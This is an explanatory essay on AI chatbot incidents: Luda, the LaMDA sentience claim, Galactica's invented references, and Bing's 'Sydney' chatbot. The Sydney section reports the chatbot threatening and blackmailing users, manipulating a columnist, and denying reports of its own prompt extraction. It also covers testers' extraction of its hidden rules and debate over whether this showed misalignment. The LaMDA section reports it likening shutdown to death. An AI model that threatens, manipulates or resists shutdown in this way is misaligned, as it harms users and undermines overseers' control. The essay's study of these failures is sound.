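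The Luda case did put pressure on people to apply such principles. In the weeks after the suspension, the science ministry held a seminar on AI ethics policy and promised to develop ways of teaching the subject. The case's influence is clearest in privacy. Headline writers presented the government's planned data protection rules for AI as a way to prevent "a second Luda", and the commission announced the fine together with a checklist that developers could use to examine their own services.

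Scatter Lab published its own ethical guidelines in early 2022. That August it replaced them with an AI Chatbot Ethics Checklist, written with a government research institute, academics, lawyers and civic organizations. The checklist follows the ten requirements of the national standards, discusses the first Luda's failures and sets goals for a new version, which the company planned to release later that year. Oh finds the checklist contradictory because it describes Luda as mere technology in some places and as a "precious friend" in others. The checklist also quotes users who said they missed Luda terribly, using their attachment to the character as an argument for bringing it back.

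That attachment has since become a separate concern. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a test of how AI models handle risks specific to Korean culture, includes an example of a user who confesses love to Luda and becomes obsessed with it. Luda's name has entered safety testing, as Tay's did, but for a danger that received little attention in 2021.

The evidence linking Luda to South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general AI law that parliament passed in December 2024, is weaker. Lawmakers introduced the first comprehensive bill in 2021, the year after Luda's launch, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. That timing suggests a link, but *South Korea’s Evolving AI Regulations* (Lee, 2025) dates the idea to July 2020, five months before the launch. It mentions Luda, election deepfakes and a wave of fake pornography in 2024 among the AI risks that became prominent before the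 act passed, but does not say that Luda caused the law. *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) draws a slightly closer connection by including Luda's abusive language among the social risks that the act tries to reduce.

Even so, the new law would do little to punish a company that released another chatbot like Luda. Its strictest duties apply to uses such as health care, hiring and lending. The act took effect on January 22, 2026, but regulators will not impose fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than a third of what Scatter Lab had to pay under the older privacy law.

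## LaMDA and Galactica, 2022: a claim of sentience and invented facts

In March 2021, a group of researchers warned that people would mistake fluent text from language models for the words of someone who understood what they were saying. Two events in 2022 seemed to support this warning. In June, a Google engineer said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and in November, Meta released Galactica, which wrote confident scientific prose that was often false.

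### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big and listed several problems with ever larger ones. Training used a lot of energy, and the people most exposed to climate change were unlikely to benefit from the models. Text from the internet overrepresented dominant groups and their prejudices, and companies collected too much of it for anyone to document. Bender and colleagues also argued that researchers were spending their time raising scores on language tests without bringing machines any closer to understanding language.

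Readers work out what a writer means partly by guessing what the writer believes and what the two of them both know. They do this automatically, even with a stranger's text. Bender and colleagues argued that a language model has no intention for readers to discover, because it learns only which words tend to go together, but that readers attribute one to it anyway. Their paper called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability ("stochastic" means random) without reference to meaning.

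One danger is that people miss mistakes in fluent text. The paper's example is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". Another danger is that nobody is accountable for the truth of a model's statements.

Researchers still dispute the claim that language models have no grasp of meaning, and it has become harder to defend as later models have learned to solve difficult problems in mathematics and programming. Even if the claim is wrong, the warning about readers still applies, because people can also read too much into a capable system.

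### The dispute at Google

The paper was famous before it came out. In late 2020, managers at Google told Timnit Gebru, who led the company's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She set conditions and said she would arrange to leave if they weren't met. In December Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said the company had fired her.

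Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He had some grounds for this, since the paper repeats an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, which Google researchers later argued was far too high. But conference reviewers routinely raise such objections, and this paper passed their review.

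More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. The published paper lists its fourth author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether". Bender's slides from a talk that September name Mitchell and three other contributors who are missing from the author list.

The dispute helped make language models a central subject of AI ethics, along with the power of companies over the researchers who criticize them. Before the dispute, researchers had already measured how readily models produce abuse, and GPT-3, the large model that OpenAI released in 2020, would have drawn scrutiny anyway. The dispute mainly gave the field a famous case and a phrase that outsiders remembered, "stochastic parrot," which the American Dialect Society made its AI-related word of the year for 2023.

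### What Lemoine claimed about LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began talking to LaMDA in the fall of 2021 to check whether it produced hate speech. Google had trained LaMDA for conversation on 1.56 trillion words and then adjusted it using people's ratings of its replies. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) broke the story in the Washington Post on June 11. Prater (2022) reported in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* that Lemoine thought the chatbot had the thoughts and feelings of a human child.

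His main evidence was a long conversation that he and a colleague had with LaMDA. LaMDA called itself a person, described its emotions and compared being turned off to death. Lemoine (2022) published the transcript as *Is LaMDA Sentient?* and said he had combined several sessions and edited some of the questions, but none of the answers.

The wording of the questions is a bigger problem than the editing. Early on, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (Shardlow and Przybyła, 2022) argues that such a question pushes a language model to answer as a sentient being would. Google's researchers had already shown that LaMDA would speak as Mount Everest when they set up the conversation that way. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine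 replied that LaMDA had told her what she wanted to hear, but the same explanation could apply equally well to his own conversation.

Lemoine was more cautious than the headlines suggested. His internal report said that nobody could yet say definitively whether LaMDA was sentient, according to Popular Science's *Unpacking Google’s ‘sentient’ AI controversy*. He later wrote that no scientific framework existed for deciding the question and that his opinion rested on his religious beliefs.

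Google put Lemoine on leave in early June for breaching confidentiality. *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says he had hired a lawyer for LaMDA and spoken to a member of the House Judiciary Committee. Lemoine said that he had only introduced them and that LaMDA had hired the lawyer itself (Lodewick, 2022, *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). Google said its ethicists and engineers had reviewed his concerns and found no evidence of sentience "(and lots of evidence against it)", but its statement did not describe that evidence. The company fired him in July.

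### Objections to the claim and to the debate

AI researchers overwhelmingly sided with Google against Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient. In a Fortune article on their reactions, Kahn (2022) wrote that if they could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong.

Shardlow and Przybyła argued in detail that LaMDA was not conscious. They used integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. Under this theory, a network that passes information in only one direction, as LaMDA's does while it computes each word, is not conscious. They added that LaMDA could not learn from a conversation and that its only memory of one was the text so far. Scientists disagree about the theory, however, and the argument that engineers could exactly repeat LaMDA's training would not persuade philosophers who think a deterministic system could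 be conscious.

Gebru and Mitchell replied in the Washington Post on June 17 that they had warned Google about this. They mostly blamed technology companies, whose leaders had encouraged talk of nearly conscious machines. They said the debate hid the harm that language models were already doing, including bias and the exploitation of workers. This was a version of the distraction argument, applied to sentience instead of extinction. They also argued that calling a product sentient makes its faults look like the acts of an independent being, when a company is responsible for them.

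Lemoine partly agreed with them. After his dismissal, he said LaMDA was racist and biased as well as sentient, according to a second article by Prater. His complaint about racism and bias drew far less attention than his claim of sentience.

### Research on AI sentience since 2022

Some philosophers thought the question deserved a better answer than Google had given. David Chalmers of New York University said the company's mention of evidence had made him curious about what such evidence would be, and he spoke about this at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in November 2022. He put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious at under 10 percent, partly because they lacked lasting memory and internal feedback. But engineers were already working on these features, and he put the chance that more advanced successors would be conscious within a decade at 20 percent or more.

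In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues listed 14 properties that scientific theories associate with consciousness and checked several AI systems for them. They found no strong candidate for consciousness and no obvious technical barrier to building one. Lemoine had relied on LaMDA's statements about itself, which are weak evidence because language models train on many human descriptions of feelings and can produce a convincing one whether or not they feel anything. The 2023 method instead examines how a system works, though it depends on theories that may be wrong.

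Companies have begun to act on the possibility that AI models are conscious. Anthropic hired a researcher to study the welfare of its models in 2024, and in August 2025 it gave some of them the ability to end abusive conversations. As of 2026, researchers still have no accepted test for consciousness in AI. In January 2026, the research organization Rethink Priorities published a model that combines several views of consciousness. Its results counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively.

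According to a photo caption that Fortune later added to Prater's article, many people have become convinced that chatbots are conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has warned about this belief and argues that companies should not build systems that seem conscious.

### What Galactica was for

Google's technical paper *LaMDA* (2022) reports that making the model larger improved it on every measure but left it far behind people in safety and "groundedness", the extent to which readers can check its statements against a known source. Letting the model use outside sources was a more promising remedy. Ten months later, Meta released Galactica, a model for science that relied on what it had learned in training.

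In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) presented a model meant to help scientists who could not keep up with new research. Search engines find papers, but people still have to read and combine them. The researchers hoped a single model could write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes, suggest references and find hidden connections between studies. They trained it mainly on 48 million papers and other scientific documents instead of general web pages. Galactica did well on many tests and scored a record 77.6 percent on a set of questions about medical research.

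The way Galactica produced references shows how it could be both useful and false. Its training data had special markers around each reference. When Galactica reached an opening marker, it predicted the most likely title and author, just as it predicted any other words. Taylor and colleagues compared its largest version with programs that search a list of real papers.

| Task | Number of examples | Galactica correct | Best search program correct |
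|---|---|---|---|
| Name the paper that introduced a machine learning method or dataset | 644 | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| Name the paper that introduced a concept from another field | 110 | 69.1% | 17.3% |
| Supply the missing reference in a passage from a paper | 1,869 | 36.6% | 8.2% |

Galactica easily beat the search programs, but on the most realistic task it was wrong almost two-thirds of the time. Many of the wrong answers may have been real papers that did not belong there. Unlike a search program, though, Galactica could also invent a paper by combining a plausible title with the name of a real researcher who never wrote it.

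Better data did not solve the problem. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Galactica scored 26 percent, compared with 21 percent for Meta's general model OPT. Taylor and colleagues concluded that poor training data was not the only cause. A model can learn from true sentences what a scientific statement looks like and then write a false one in the same style. The researchers also said that products based on language models would need some way to verify their output.

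### Three days online

Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica on November 15, 2022. On the website, Meta warned that language models can make things up, but it also advertised Galactica's ability to summarize papers and write encyclopedia articles. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

Michael Black, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked Galactica about subjects he knew and reported that every answer was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Vice reported in *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* that some answers cited nonexistent papers under real researchers' names. The Decoder reported in *Danger to science* that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, found that 85 percent of an article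 Galactica generated about him was false.

Other users asked for nonsense. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) gives the example of an encyclopedia entry about a supposed paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Black's examples were more worrying because only an expert would notice the errors. The computer scientist Willie Agnew found that the site returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS". Meta had apparently repeated the mistake critics had found in Microsoft's Zo.

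Meta closed the demonstration on Thursday, its third day. It thanked users for their feedback and left the model available to researchers. *SciDFM* (2024), a paper on a later science model, still used two versions of Galactica for comparison. In VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica, the doomed model launched two weeks before ChatGPT* (2023), Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, said the company had wanted to avoid misleading people and had probably misjudged their expectations.

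LeCun blamed the critics, tweeting that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". He compared Galactica to driver assistance, which helps drivers but does not replace them. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work he hypes* (2022), replied that Meta, not Marcus, had decided to close the demonstration. The comparison with driver assistance is fair for experts who check every sentence, but it conflicts with LeCun's promise of a complete paper.

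By 2024 LeCun thought that events had proved him right. *Who killed Galactica* (Naik, 2024) quotes him as saying that language models had not hurt scientific publishing and had probably helped it. Publishing has survived, but Black had reason to worry about fake science. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, reported about 100 invented references in about 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS.

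### Why ChatGPT fared better

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, less than two weeks after Meta closed the Galactica site. ChatGPT also invented facts and references. On December 5, the programming forum Stack Overflow temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT because too many were wrong. ChatGPT still reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, according to VentureBeat. Meta's Joelle Pineau said that Galactica had invented things less often than other models, but the VentureBeat article gives no figures.

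OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT and Galactica's website both warned about invented facts, so people's expectations probably mattered more than the warnings. Meta offered Galactica to scientists as a writing aid, and false references made it unfit for that purpose. ChatGPT's users could ask for a poem or a recipe and be satisfied. OpenAI had also used human feedback to train ChatGPT to follow instructions and refuse some requests, while Galactica would write an article under almost any title.

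Meta's reputation may also have hurt Galactica. Fortune (2023) recalled that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 had already brought a "barrage of bad press" in the summer of 2022. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge but it spat out alarmingly plausible nonsense* placed Galactica in a line of failures going back to Tay.

### What changed after LaMDA

Lemoine's claim most clearly influenced the study of machine minds through Chalmers's talk, since Chalmers named the episode as his starting point. The subject's later growth is harder to attribute to the claim, because philosophers had already written about the moral status of AI for years and ChatGPT soon gave millions of people a chatbot that could discuss its own feelings.

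The claim also led to research on how people humanize software. Shardlow and Przybyła responded to it with a paper examining the language of both specialists and journalists. Of the first 100 abstracts from a major 2022 conference on language technology, 81 concerned language models, and 32 of those used human terms for a model, such as "understands" or "knows". They judged Google's LaMDA paper careful compared with the Washington Post's report.

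Concern about how people respond to chatbots is much older than LaMDA. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA, was disturbed by how readily people confided in his program. Later researchers could also build on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper by Bender and colleagues. *From Pixels to Personas* (2024), a study of chatbots that describe themselves in human terms, cites that paper and *Mirages*, a 2023 paper on humanlike dialogue systems.

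It is just as hard to credit Lemoine with changes in chatbot design. In September 2022 DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot with rules against claiming to have feelings or a human identity, but its developers had probably begun that work before his claim became public.

### What changed after Galactica

Galactica had a more direct effect on how Meta released its next model. In February 2023 the company announced LLaMA, which it would make available to AI researchers, who had to apply for access, Fortune reported. When asked why, LeCun said people had thrown "vitriol at our face" the last time Meta made a language model available to everyone. Pineau said Meta had also learned to publish a guide to responsible use with its models.

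LeCun's explanation omits that Meta had also required researchers to apply for the largest version of OPT in May 2022, six months before Galactica, so the company was returning to an earlier policy. The restriction did not last. Someone leaked LLaMA within about a week, and Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use in July 2023.

Galactica probably did little to start research on factual accuracy. TruthfulQA dates from 2021, Google had measured groundedness before Galactica existed, and other researchers were already connecting models to search systems. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, recorded the withdrawal in its public monitor of AI incidents as *Meta's Galactica AI Pulled After Spreading Misinformation and Harmful Content* (2022). The entry is not an official OECD view, and its summary is AI-generated.

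ChatGPT did more than Galactica to make invented facts a recognized risk. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology listed "confabulation", its term for confidently stated falsehoods, among 12 risks of generative AI.

Researchers in both fields study the problem. Bender and colleagues treated false but fluent text as a failure of accountability, while alignment researchers ask how to make a model's answers match what its information supports. In 2025 OpenAI researchers argued that developers had encouraged models to guess by using tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty. If they are right, training Galactica on more accurate papers would not have been enough to stop it from inventing facts.

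## Bing's "Sydney", 2023: one failure read in two ways

Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The new Bing included a chatbot built on an OpenAI model that Microsoft called more powerful than ChatGPT. Over the next ten days, the chatbot threatened several users and urged a newspaper columnist to leave his wife. Some AI safety researchers treated this as a visible failure of alignment, while other critics thought that talk of a sinister machine drew attention away from more ordinary harms. The Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause in AI development six weeks after the launch, but the timing alone doesn't show that the chatbot's behavior prompted the letter.

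### From the launch to the five-turn limit

At first, only a limited group of testers could use the chatbot, and some immediately tried to make it reveal its instructions. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, obtained a list of its rules and its internal code name, Sydney, and posted them on Twitter. Five days later he asked the chatbot what it knew about him. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* reports that it correctly recited public details about him and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It also told him that its rules were more important than not harming him. Mowshowitz (2023) included that line in a long roundup of the week's examples in *AI #1*.

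Other testers got hostile replies to harmless requests. One asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing. In the part of the exchange that the programmer Simon Willison published, the chatbot gave the date as February 12, 2023, then insisted that the year was 2022 and the film wasn't out yet. Before the messages disappeared, the philosopher Seth Lazar recorded the chatbot threatening to blackmail and ruin him. It compared an Associated Press reporter, Matt O'Brien, to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. O'Brien knew the program could not think or feel, but he said in NPR's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* that this didn't stop a person from being unsettled.

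In the best-known conversation, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to the chatbot for two hours on the evening of February 14. Roose (2023) described the conversation in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* and published the transcript. He introduced the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds hidden desires, and asked the chatbot to describe its own and be "as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot first wrote that this was only an experiment and "not the real me", then that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive. When Roose pressed for its most extreme wishes, it mentioned engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, and a filter deleted the message.

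After about an hour, the chatbot told Roose that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. It kept returning to this declaration for most of the second hour and insisted that his marriage was unhappy. When Roose asked for help buying a garden rake, the chatbot helped, but then went back to asking whether he liked Sydney. The Times put the story on its front page.

Several writers thought Roose had prompted the behavior he reported. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, complained that he did not explain how his questions shaped the answers. Mowshowitz compared his technique to the way reporters win a source's trust, and pointed out that the declaration of love, which Roose said came "out of nowhere", followed a request for a secret. Roose himself wrote that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone and that it was not sentient. His questions explain the dark fantasies, which he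 asked for, better than they explain the chatbot's behavior in the second hour, much of which he spent trying to change the subject.

Microsoft had already responded to the earlier complaints in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week. The company reported that 71 percent of ratings for the AI-written answers were positive, but conceded that in chats of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or respond in "a style we didn’t intend". On February 17, the day after Roose's column appeared, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. The chatbot also began ending conversations when people asked about its feelings. By the end of March, Microsoft had gradually raised the limits to 20 exchanges per conversation and 200 per day, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023). Unlike Tay and Galactica,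 the product stayed online throughout.

### The complaint from India

A tester in India had reported similar behavior almost three months earlier. On November 23, 2022, a week before the release of ChatGPT, the tester wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had turned rude after being compared unfavorably with a robot named Sofia. When the tester threatened to report it, Sydney replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic. But Microsoft acknowledged that it had been testing a chat feature called Sydney in India since late 2020, using earlier models.

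Microsoft's executives seem not to have known about the complaint. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's web services, wrote after the launch that Sydney had operated in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later admitted that his team had missed some cases (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). The employee who answered the forum post had asked whether it was about a Bing issue.

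Gary Marcus, who had also criticized Galactica, thought this looked terrible for a company that had published a standard for responsible AI in June 2022. His *What did they know, and when did they know it?* set out a timeline that began with Tay. A few forum posts are thin evidence that anyone senior knew of the danger, but they do weaken the defense of Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who told Roose that such problems were "impossible to discover in the lab". Users had already tried an earlier version outside the lab, and at least one had described the problem.

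Scott had said earlier in February that Tay pushed Microsoft to work on avoiding similar mistakes. The company seems to have learned that specific lesson. It had a team of experts try to make the new model misbehave, and Parakhin said the developers had concentrated on accuracy, security and the usual concerns of responsible AI. As a result, Bing often declined to discuss racist material. But the tests researchers had built since Tay mostly checked for offensive language, and few measured the kind of failure Sydney showed when it told a user that he didn't love his wife.

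### Why Bing did not behave like ChatGPT

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, collected many of the first examples on the forum LessWrong. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, Hubinger (2023) wrote that he was surprised by how badly Microsoft and OpenAI had done the fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. He also raised what he called a scary hypothesis, that Bing used a more capable model than ChatGPT and that this kind of failure might be harder to remove from more capable models. He had helped write the December 2022 paper in which larger models more often expressed a wish for resources or self-preservation.

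Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, proposed a simpler explanation in a comment on Hubinger's post. OpenAI had used human feedback to make ChatGPT polite. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had received an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, and in its hurry had only trained it to imitate sample conversations. A model trained this way learns to continue any conversation plausibly. If the exchange starts to resemble a quarrel, the model is likely to produce a hostile message, which makes further hostile messages more likely, and nothing in its training counteracts the escalation.

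Part of this guess proved correct when Microsoft confirmed on March 14, 2023 that Bing had been running on GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the model without more training, because reducing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time. OpenAI's own version of GPT-4, which had months of additional training, did not threaten people in the same way. This counts against Hubinger's hypothesis, since the capable model behaved much better after more work.

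It is unclear whether Microsoft used any human feedback before the February launch. A December 2023 New Yorker article, written with the cooperation of Microsoft executives, describes hundreds of workers rating the model's answers, but they may have done this work after the launch. Microsoft has never published a full account. Lighter training is therefore a probable cause, but the stronger claim that Bing had no training from human feedback is only an inference.

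Microsoft's explanation was that the chatbot drifted in long conversations. It could lose track of which question it was answering, and it tended to copy the user's tone. Parakhin added on Twitter that the model sometimes confused who had said what, and then predicted what an angry user would write next instead of replying to the user. Microsoft therefore limited the length of conversations, and the strangest exchanges became rarer. But the same update made the chatbot avoid questions about itself, so the improvement doesn't show that length was the main problem. The chatbot had also threatened von Hagen in answer to a simple question about what it knew of him. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called it disingenuous to treat the failures as merely a matter of tone.

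A third possible cause, and a new one, was that Bing could search the web while it talked, and the web was filling up with articles about Bing. When von Hagen asked about himself, it could find his tweets about its secret rules. When a user gave it an Ars Technica article about a way to extract its instructions, it denied the report. When a Futurism reporter asked about the journalist who wrote that article, it called him "the culprit and the enemy". Gwern warned of a feedback loop in which people shared the most alarming replies, the search engine found them, and the chatbot used them as a description of how Sydney talks.

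Search clearly contributed to some replies, because they referred to the press coverage. But it cannot explain how the behavior began, because the Indian tester complained before there was any coverage for Sydney to read. That complaint also complicates the other explanations. Parakhin said that Microsoft had gradually replaced its own model with OpenAI's, and nobody outside the company knows which one called the tester doomed. If it was Microsoft's older model, the fault probably lay in the company's training data or instructions, and GPT-4 only made the insults more fluent.

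### The argument over whether Bing was misaligned

Hubinger used a modest definition of misalignment. By that standard, the headline of his post is hard to dispute, because the chatbot threatened customers and Microsoft presumably did not want it to.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought that most of the examples did not show misalignment. He argued that when a language model writes that it is thinking about ways to kill someone, this does not imply that any process inside the model is planning a killing. The model may just have produced the sort of line that fits the scene. In his view, evidence of dangerous misalignment would be text that led someone to do harm, or text that the model had optimized to have that effect.

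Others replied that this was too confident. One commenter pointed out that researchers had no principled way to distinguish "hallucination" from planning by looking at the output. Another imagined a model that could send requests over the internet and had just written a death threat. The model would choose its next action partly based on what it had already written, so convincingly playing a murderous character might do as much damage as a real intention. In February 2023 this was hypothetical, because Bing could search and talk but do little else. The concern matters more now that developers let language models run commands and operate computers.

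Writers who worried about extinction were generally careful about what they concluded from Bing. Although the nonprofit 80,000 Hours advises people to work on problems of that kind, its article *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* concluded that Bing was not the sort of misaligned AI to be most concerned about, because Bing probably had no goals in the sense that arguments like Bostrom's about power-seeking require. The article compared the launch to releasing a buggy video game, but it took the episode as evidence that companies in a race may release systems before they are ready.

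In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Karnofsky asked whether the chatbot's behavior showed the first signs of the dangers he had written about, and answered "yes and no". He was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, at the time, so his opinion mattered more than most. He thought that the chatbot was probably acting out a kind of story it had seen before, that Microsoft could fix it fairly easily, and that it posed no risk of global catastrophe. He was more disturbed that nobody could say why it behaved as it did. Companies were building ever larger models with little idea of what was going on inside them, and competition could lead them to release a much more powerful one that they understood just as poorly. He also warned that a quick fix might falsely reassure people.

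Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, made the strongest claim, telling TIME that "Sydney is a warning shot" and that he expected systems like it to become existentially dangerous. The American Spectator's *Bing's New AI Assistant Went Rogue* expressed hope that the failure would be a "Sputnik moment" that brought many more people into AI safety.

Gwern later objected to the idea of a warning shot. By definition nothing terrible happens in one, so whether an event counts as a warning depends on what the observer already believes. The same chatbot could be an omen to Leahy and an easily patched bug to someone else. Gwern drew a comparison with the Three Mile Island accident, which caused a far greater reaction than several more damaging nuclear accidents. This argument resembles Kasperson and colleagues' account of signal value, except that Gwern thinks people can identify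 the signal only in retrospect.

### Critics of the alarm

The Guardian's *Misplaced fears of an ‘evil’ ChatGPT obscure the real harm being done* (2023) said that Roose's transcript had intensified a "moral panic". The column repeated Bender's description of language models as stochastic parrots and blamed people's old habit of treating machines as human. It argued that the neglected harm was the environmental impact of training and running such models. This is a clear example of the distraction argument, although the harm it names is unrelated to what Bing did.

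Experts who spoke to the Washington Post for *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* focused more on the chatbot's behavior. Narayanan said that Bing sometimes defamed living people or suggested that users harm others, and often left users deeply disturbed. He called the speed of the release irresponsible. Timnit Gebru attributed the humanlike replies to online conversations in the training data and compared the episode with Galactica. Marcus said companies were using the public as subjects in an experiment. Their criticisms did not depend on the chatbot having intentions, so they could reject the frightening story about Sydney and still consider the product dangerous.

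Others worried mainly about persuasion. Roose wrote that he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with such models. He feared that the models would learn to influence people, sometimes persuading them to act destructively. In another Times column that month, Ezra Klein wrote that he was less frightened of Sydney playing a character from science fiction than of a chatbot that had access to his personal data and quietly manipulated him for an advertiser. That chatbot would be doing exactly what its owner wanted, so the danger Klein described didn't depend on it rebelling.

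This worry falls partly in both fields. Existing chatbots can manipulate people, and many accounts of how a more capable AI might escape control also involve it persuading people to do things. Roose, an experienced technology reporter, lost sleep over a conversation that he knew was a product of statistics. Such a conversation might have hurt a lonely or ill person much more, and later lawsuits over users' deaths alleged this kind of harm.

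Both sides blamed much of the failure on haste. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had said at the launch that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. 80,000 Hours and Karnofsky thought the race could one day lead to catastrophe, while Narayanan thought it was already hurting people. Their proposals could have overlapped too, since longer testing before release would have helped with both dangers. But the public argument over the next few months was about which danger deserved attention.

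### The pause letter and the reply to it

In an open letter dated March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By the time the press reported it widely a week later, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and more than a thousand others had signed, and the total eventually passed 30,000. The institute raised both short-term and long-term concerns, asking whether machines should flood people's information channels with propaganda, whether they should take over all jobs, and whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might replace them.

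The letter does not mention Bing or Sydney. It uses GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier, as the threshold for the pause. It states that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper in which Microsoft researchers saw "sparks" of general intelligence in the model. Both sources concern what the model could do, such as pass professional exams, and not how an earlier version had treated Roose.

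Leahy signed the letter five weeks after calling Sydney a warning shot. Marcus signed too, and in an essay that week he wrote that he worried about "mediocre AI" that was unreliable but widely used, citing Bing and GPT-4 as examples. His concern was the careless use of weak systems, and he said he did not think language models were close to superintelligence.

Elsewhere, people mostly cited the Bing launch as evidence of a race. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little, and argued in TIME for an indefinite worldwide halt. He quoted Nadella's remark about making Google dance as proof that the industry was not behaving sanely, but did not base his argument on the chatbot's threats. Bengio wrote in April that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier, and said he had changed his mind because the progress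 that led to ChatGPT and its successors was unexpectedly fast.

The letter's first footnote lists "Stochastic Parrots" alongside Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as if the two supported the same conclusion. On March 31, Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who had written the parrots paper, published a reply. They objected that the letter dwelt on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored the harms of systems already in use, including worker exploitation, the taking of people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including marks to identify AI-generated content. But they wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products do.

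The reply does not mention Sydney either, which is more surprising because their paper had warned that readers would attribute a mind to fluent text. A few weeks before the reply, a front-page story had described this happening to a man who knew better. If Sydney had been central to the dispute, they would have had good reason to cite it. They were answering a letter about GPT-4 and longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the distant future.

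### The extinction statement and the charge of panic

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Kevin Scott of Microsoft also signed it, three months after describing Roose's conversation as part of the learning process.

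The short statement names no system, so its causes have to come from the signers' own accounts. Hinton's was the most influential. He left Google that spring, and in interviews from the beginning of May he said that recent language models had convinced him that digital intelligence might soon surpass human intelligence. The New York Times reported that Hinton thought Google had been a careful steward of its technology until Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing and threatened Google's main business. Here too, the important factor was competition, which a polite chatbot would also have caused.

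GPT-4 and ChatGPT therefore explain the letter and the statement better than Sydney does. ChatGPT was already very popular before Bing's launch, GPT-4 impressed experts who were hard to impress, and the organizers had worked on long-term risks for years. Sydney may still have helped, because it gave readers a vivid picture of an AI that its makers could not control, only weeks before the letter claimed that no one could reliably control such systems. That is a reason to look for an effect on the public, but the texts and the signers provide little evidence that Sydney influenced the people who wrote and promoted the letter and the statement.

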